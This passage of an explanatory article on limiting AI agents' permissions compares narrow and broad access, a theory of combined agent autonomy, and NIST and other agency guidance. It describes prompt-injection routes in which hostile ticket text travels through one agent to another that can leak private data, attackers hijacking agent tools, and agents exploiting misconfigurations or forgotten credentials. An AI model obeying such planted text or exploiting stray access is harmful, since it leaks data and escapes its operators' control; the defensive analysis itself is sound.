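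The comparison has to continue after launch. The Australian Signals Directorate describes an imagined organisation that gave a purchasing agent broad access to its finance systems, email and contracts, and reviewed those permissions only once, at deployment. Other agents came to rely on the purchasing agent. An attacker who took over a minor tool in its workflow gained all of its permissions, altered contracts and approved payments. The logs looked normal because every action came from a trusted identity. The agencies recommend regular audits to find permissions that have gradually drifted from what someone approved.

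#### The cost to developers

A company that tests only for leaks will tend to choose limits that nobody can work with. It should run the same old tickets with the broad and the narrow permissions and compare the results:

- **Refused legitimate calls:** the share of calls that a job needed and the harness blocked.
- **Delay:** the extra time per job, including time spent waiting for a person.
- **User burden:** the number of approval requests per job, and how long people take over each.

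Even a low rate of wrong refusals per call can disrupt many jobs. If each job takes 40 calls and each call has an independent 1% chance of being wrongly refused, about a third of jobs will have at least one wrong refusal. The company should therefore also report the share of jobs that a refusal interrupted.

If developers approve every request of a certain kind, someone should check a sample of those requests. If the sampled requests were all harmless, an administrator can add a rule that permits that kind.

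### Several agents in one company

Suppose the company adds a second agent that reads merged pull requests in all 40 repositories and publishes release notes on the web. Hostile text in ticket 412 can reach a pull request description through the bug-fixing agent, and the second agent may read that description while it has access to private data and a way to send it out. Together the two agents meet the leak condition, but a reviewer checking either agent's table would not see the route.

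Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, argues that companies should therefore assess what an agent's permissions amount to when they combine with those of the agents it can influence. The theory begins with the distance between two actions in a company's structure:

*d* = *F* × 2^−(2*D* + 1)

*D* is the depth of the smallest unit that contains both resources, with the whole company at depth 0 and a department at depth 1. *F* is a multiplier from 1 to 2 that rises with the sensitivity of the resources. Two actions on the same resource have a distance of zero.

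In the example, the report repository belongs to Engineering and the payroll repository to Finance, so the smallest unit containing both is the whole company. If payroll has a sensitivity multiplier of 1.75, Parisel's second-highest value, the distance between them is 1.75 × 0.5 = 0.875. The distance between two Engineering repositories is at most 2 × 0.125 = 0.25. Each step down the tree divides the distance by four, while sensitivity can at most double it, so even the most sensitive pair within one department is closer than an ordinary pair in different departments.

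Parisel then draws a graph of the agents, with an arrow from one agent to another if two conditions hold. The first agent must be able to write something the second can read, and the greatest distance between anything the first can write and anything the second can read must be at least a threshold the company chooses. With a threshold of 0.4, an arrow runs from the bug-fixing agent to the release-notes agent because the release-notes agent can read payroll. If the company restricts the release-notes agent to Engineering's repositories, the arrow disappears.

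Agents that can message each other directly count as connected in both directions, since an agent that delegates a task also reads the reply. An agent's effective autonomy includes its own actions and those of every agent it can reach, directly or through other agents. This definition covers agents that have no access to sensitive data but can approve another agent's access to it. An ordinary permissions review may overlook them.

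In this example, the method misses the risk that hostile text in a pull request could lead the release-notes agent to publish the report code, even after the restriction. If that agent could read only the report repository, the distance would be zero and no positive threshold would produce an arrow. Parisel deliberately leaves what happens at a shared resource to ordinary least privilege, and cautions that the distance measures a configuration and isn't evidence that data flows. The graph helps find agents whose reach crosses departments, but someone still has to check who can write to each shared resource and what its readers can do. Here, the release-notes agent should work only from summaries that a reviewer has written.

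The two main unsolved problems in authorising agents are limits on combined permissions and enforcement while an agent runs, according to a review of 89 sources by Surapani and colleagues. The six agencies' guidance describes a hypothetical case close to this company's. An organisation lets an agent sort support tickets and look up account details, and adds an outside scheduling component with broad access. An attacker compromises the component, and the agent keeps relying on permission decisions it stored at start-up. The attacker then reaches neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds. Checking permission at each request would have helped with the outdated decisions, and separating the agents would have helped contain the attacker.

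### How the table compares with official guidance

*Back to the Future*, a post from the American standards agency NIST, criticises four common practices: sharing a person's credentials with an agent, using long-lived keys, granting broad access, and running agents under a local user's account. The narrow version of the example avoids all four, which the first version used. NIST also warns that an agent with strict limits may still exploit a vulnerability or find a forgotten credential, which is a reason to search the report repository for passwords that still work before the agent starts.

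Some of the limits in the table are enforced only by the company's own software, because no tracker token covers just one comment on one ticket. NIST points to the Rich Authorization Requests standard, which lets a program request permission for a more precisely described action. If the tracker supported this standard, it could refuse a second comment itself, and a fault in the staged-write job would matter less.

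OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of software security risks, has a list for the accounts and keys that programs use. According to Infosys' *Enterprise AI identity and access architecture*, the leading risks on that list include leaked secrets, long-lived credentials and excessive permissions. The narrow version of the permission set addresses all three. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends OWASP's work for planning defences, but notes that OWASP's 2025 list for language models concentrates on weaknesses of the models and may miss attacks specific to agents.

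The six agencies go further than the example. They want each agent to have its own cryptographic identity in a register, and logs that the agent can't write to. The company should add such logs to its table, because its comparison of granted and used permissions depends on an accurate log. The agencies also advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. An agent that reads private code and customers' messages arguably fails that test. Under the narrow version, the bug fix can fairly be called low-risk, since the agent can make only three changes, all reversible, but the migration would not be low-risk if the agent applied it.

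The agencies call for control points throughout an agent's work and list network traffic and the deletion of critical records as actions for a person to approve, but NIST warns that too many requests lead people to click "allow" without thinking. Anthropic's test, in which most people approved a plainly dangerous command, supports the warning. In an ordinary bug fix, the example company asks for a person's decision only once, at the pull request review, and relies on the sandbox and the mirror for the rest. It does follow the agencies in having the operators, not the agent, decide when approval is necessary, which adds no work for users.

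NIST, NSA and CISA wrote their guidance mainly for organisations that train and test very capable agents, though they say the practices may also suit companies that deploy such agents. Their advice on access closely matches the table: only the access the task needs, infrastructure that serves one job, and a strict allowlist behind a monitored gateway. They also tell organisations to expect that agents will often find and exploit misconfigurations.

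Their definition of an incident covers significant actions that nobody instructed, so it would include a serious mistaken deletion that broke the company's rules. It excludes actions that result from prompt injection, because an attacker instructed them. A company that copied the definition into its procedures would therefore need to handle the malicious ticket through its ordinary security process.

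NIST has not yet published detailed requirements for agents like this one. In a February NIST draft, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask how to set least privilege for an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* announces separate sets of security controls for single agents and for groups of agents, but as of 20 October 2026 NIST had listed no draft of either.
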